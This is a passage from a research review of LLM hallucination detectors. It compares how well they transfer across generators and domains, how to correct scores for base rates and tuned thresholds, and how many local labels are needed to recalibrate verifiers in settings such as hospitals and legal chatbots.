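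Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every generator. All the detectors were better at catching errors by small models than errors by large ones. If a hospital upgrades to a larger generator but keeps its old verifier, the verifier will probably do somewhat worse.

These detectors also did well on new subjects. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts kept out of training, they scored between 0.86 and 0.91, about the same as on general questions. On competition mathematics they scored between 0.85 and 0.88. Semantic entropy scored only 0.60 to 0.65 on HealthBench, but on mathematics it nearly matched the detectors for one of the two generators.

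The difference from Vaddi and Vaddi's result probably comes from the training data. Obeso and colleagues trained their detectors on about 25,000 answers on many subjects, including biographies and court cases. The medical test involved the same task as the training, finding invented details in long answers. The form of the answers also mattered, since detectors trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than detectors trained on long ones.

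The labels are a weakness. Claude used web search to label both the training and the test answers. When the researchers planted errors to check this procedure, it missed 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. A detector could learn some of those mistakes in training and score higher on the test for repeating them.

An AUROC of 0.9 is also not enough for a clinic. On HealthBench, the best detectors caught about 70% of false details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of true ones. If 5% of details were false, only about 27% of the flagged details would be false. In a test on short factual questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues call impractical.

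Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, designed their detector to be separate from the generator. A second model processes the source document, the question and the response, and a simple classifier turns its activations into a probability that the response is unsupported. They trained it on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses from six generators. When they left one generator out of training and tested on its responses, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02, even when they also removed the test prompts from training.

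Both studies used fairly old generators. The six in RAGTruth date from 2023, and Obeso and colleagues' newest is from early 2025. A verifier that loses little between models of similar age may lose more on the best models of late 2026, whose remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

Changing the generator usually also changes the error rate. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight legal systems that combined four generators with two search methods. On questions about a civil code, 46% of answers contained an unsupported claim when Llama 3.1 8B used keyword search, compared with 8% when GPT-5 did. GPT-5's rate rose to 22% with a search based on meaning. Changing only the search method can therefore make a verifier's existing threshold unsuitable.

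### A new error rate

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on question sets with very different error rates. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from every set, giving 200 answers per set. The table shows AUROC for the two best methods overall.

| Question set | Wrong answers | Agreement among five samples | Model rates its own answer |
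| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 2.5% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions, web searches | 74% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 93% | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The error rate may not be why the best method changes between the sets, because the sets also contain different kinds of question, including some about misconceptions that models tend to repeat. The 0.93 figure is based on only five wrong answers, and the TruthfulQA figures are based on about 14 right ones.

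Three of the other methods, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers worse scores than wrong ones. Cherif reversed those scores before comparing the methods. A school could do the same only if it had already graded some answers, because it could not otherwise tell that the scores were backwards.

Cherif's clearest result is that a threshold tuned on one question set can perform poorly on another. For each method, he chose the threshold with the best F1 (the harmonic mean of flag precision and recall) on one question set and applied it to the others. Averaged over the six methods, thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA had an F1 of 0.85 there and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge.

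On TruthfulQA, 93% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96. The tuned thresholds scored lower than that, so even the 0.85 is no evidence that the methods can detect errors. On ARC-Challenge, flagging every answer would withhold five wrong answers and 195 right ones, for an F1 of 0.05, and the transferred thresholds scored barely higher.

Rathmayr and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, their best detector had an F1 of 0.76 across all six generators, where 35% of responses contained a hallucination. Its F1 was only 0.40 on the two GPT models, where about 10% of responses did.

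Much of that drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of responses that are bad. A verifier that catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 16% of good ones has an F1 of 0.76 when 35% of responses are bad and 0.49 when 10% are. The rest of the drop suggests that the tested verifier was also worse at recognising the GPT models' errors. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.82 on those two models and 0.84 to 0.92 on the other four.

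If only the error rate has changed, a hospital can correct the scores without retraining anything. It converts the verifier's probability of error into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose a verifier tuned at a 35% error rate assigns an answer a 50% chance of being wrong, which is odds of 1. In a domain with a 10% error rate, the odds become (10/90) / (35/65), or about 0.21, which is a 17% chance of being wrong. A system that releases only answers with at least an 80% chance of being correct would withhold this answer using the uncorrected score but release it using the corrected one.

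The correction needs only an estimate of the local error rate. Grading 200 answers is enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about four percentage points. However, the formula assumes that wrong answers have the same distribution of verifier scores as before, which was not quite true for the GPT models.

### Whether evidence travels with the claim

A verifier that compares a claim with a document may not need to know the subject, because the document supplies the evidence. If so, text-based verifiers should transfer to new domains better than detectors that use a model's activations.

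Some results support the idea that a verifier can work in a domain it was not built for. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a checker trained on FEVER, a set of general claims, that also performed well on scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims. When the researchers removed its evidence in stages, its accuracy on the new subjects approached zero after about two rounds, so it must have relied more on the documents than on what it had learned in training.

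A single threshold can also work across datasets. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small fact-checking model, reports that the model's largest version lost only 0.4% in performance when it used one threshold for every dataset instead of one tuned to each, while another checker lost 9.2%.

In medicine, how well a model works without medical tuning depends on its size. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 14,274 pairs of a claim and a biomedical article. The model had to decide whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Large general models, including GPT-5, were right 72% to 74% of the time without medical tuning. Two models with 3 billion parameters were right only 51% of the time, but reached 73% after training on synthetic medical examples.

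The evidence was enough for a large model, but a small one also needed training. It is unclear whether the small models lacked practice in checking claims or in reading medical articles, because the training gave them both. Training on general claims might have closed much of the gap without any medical examples. The large models' scores of 72% to 74% may also understate their ability, because the researchers found some wrong or debatable labels among their own models' apparent errors.

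The strongest evidence against the theory comes from *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Their verifier is entirely text-based. It uses a trained classifier to combine measurements such as how many of the answer's words and numbers appear in the source text. They used 14,900 examples from six sources, including finance and biomedical questions. When training and test examples came from the same sources, the verifier's AUROC was 0.879. When they held out one source at a time for testing, the average AUROC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

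A much simpler score, the share of the answer's words missing from the document, averaged 0.644 on the same held-out sources. It requires no training, so it had not learned patterns specific to other sources. Both methods had access to the documents, so the part that failed to transfer was the classifier's learned rule for combining the measurements. The learned part also fails to transfer in many activation-based detectors.

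A change in the form of an answer can cause false flags, for example in law. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) applied two general verifiers to 115 conversations about Indian consumer law between legal experts and a chatbot.

| Verifier | Flag precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LettuceDetect, general | 31% | 97% |
| HHEM 2.1, general | 28% | 98% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini, built for this chatbot | 54% | 94% |

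The general verifiers missed almost no hallucinations, but about 70% of their flags were false. They flagged polite offers of help, follow-up questions and common-sense remarks, because no legal document supports a sentence such as "Feel free to ask". A medical or tutoring chatbot would probably trigger the same mistakes, since they have very little to do with law. HalluDetect avoids many of them by rating how serious each suspected error is and dropping the minor ones.

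The comparison somewhat favours HalluDetect, because the annotators started from its output when they marked the errors. The explanation for the false flags is still convincing. A related problem affected EduGuard's entailment model, which also had general training, when students' forum posts left out part of their code.

How well a method splits an answer into claims can also depend on the domain. *MedScore* (2025) compares a splitter designed for medical answers with two general ones. The medical splitter kept more of the checkable information and produced few invalid claims.

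The theory is therefore about half right. A capable model can judge a clear claim against a relevant passage in a field it was not tuned for. But a trained scoring rule may not work in a new field, and a verifier built for short factual answers may flag half of an ordinary conversation.

### How many local labels recalibration needs

Liu and colleagues measured how quickly a verifier's performance recovers when it is trained on labels from the source it is tested on. For each of their six sources, they trained the classifier only on a small labelled sample from that source and tested it on other examples from the same source.

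| Local labels per source | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None, missing-word score only | 0.644 |
| 25 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 0.675 |
| 200 | 0.685 |

About 50 labels were enough to beat the untrained score, and going from 100 to 200 labels added only 0.01. All of these results are well below the original 0.879. That figure was probably inflated in the same way as ReDeEP's, because a classifier trained on all six sources could learn which sources had more errors.

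These small numbers apply to a classifier with only a few inputs. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a larger text-based detector failed completely with 2,100 labelled examples and became usable at about 5,300.

In at least two of Liu and colleagues' sources, about half of the answers seem to have been wrong, so 100 labeled answers included about 50 errors. A hospital where 5% of answers are wrong would need to label about 1,000 to find that many errors.

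A hospital with only 100 or 200 graded answers would therefore do better to start with a method that needs no training, such as repeated sampling or a strong general model given the relevant guideline. It can use the graded answers to estimate the error rate, choose the threshold and check that correct answers tend to score better than wrong ones.
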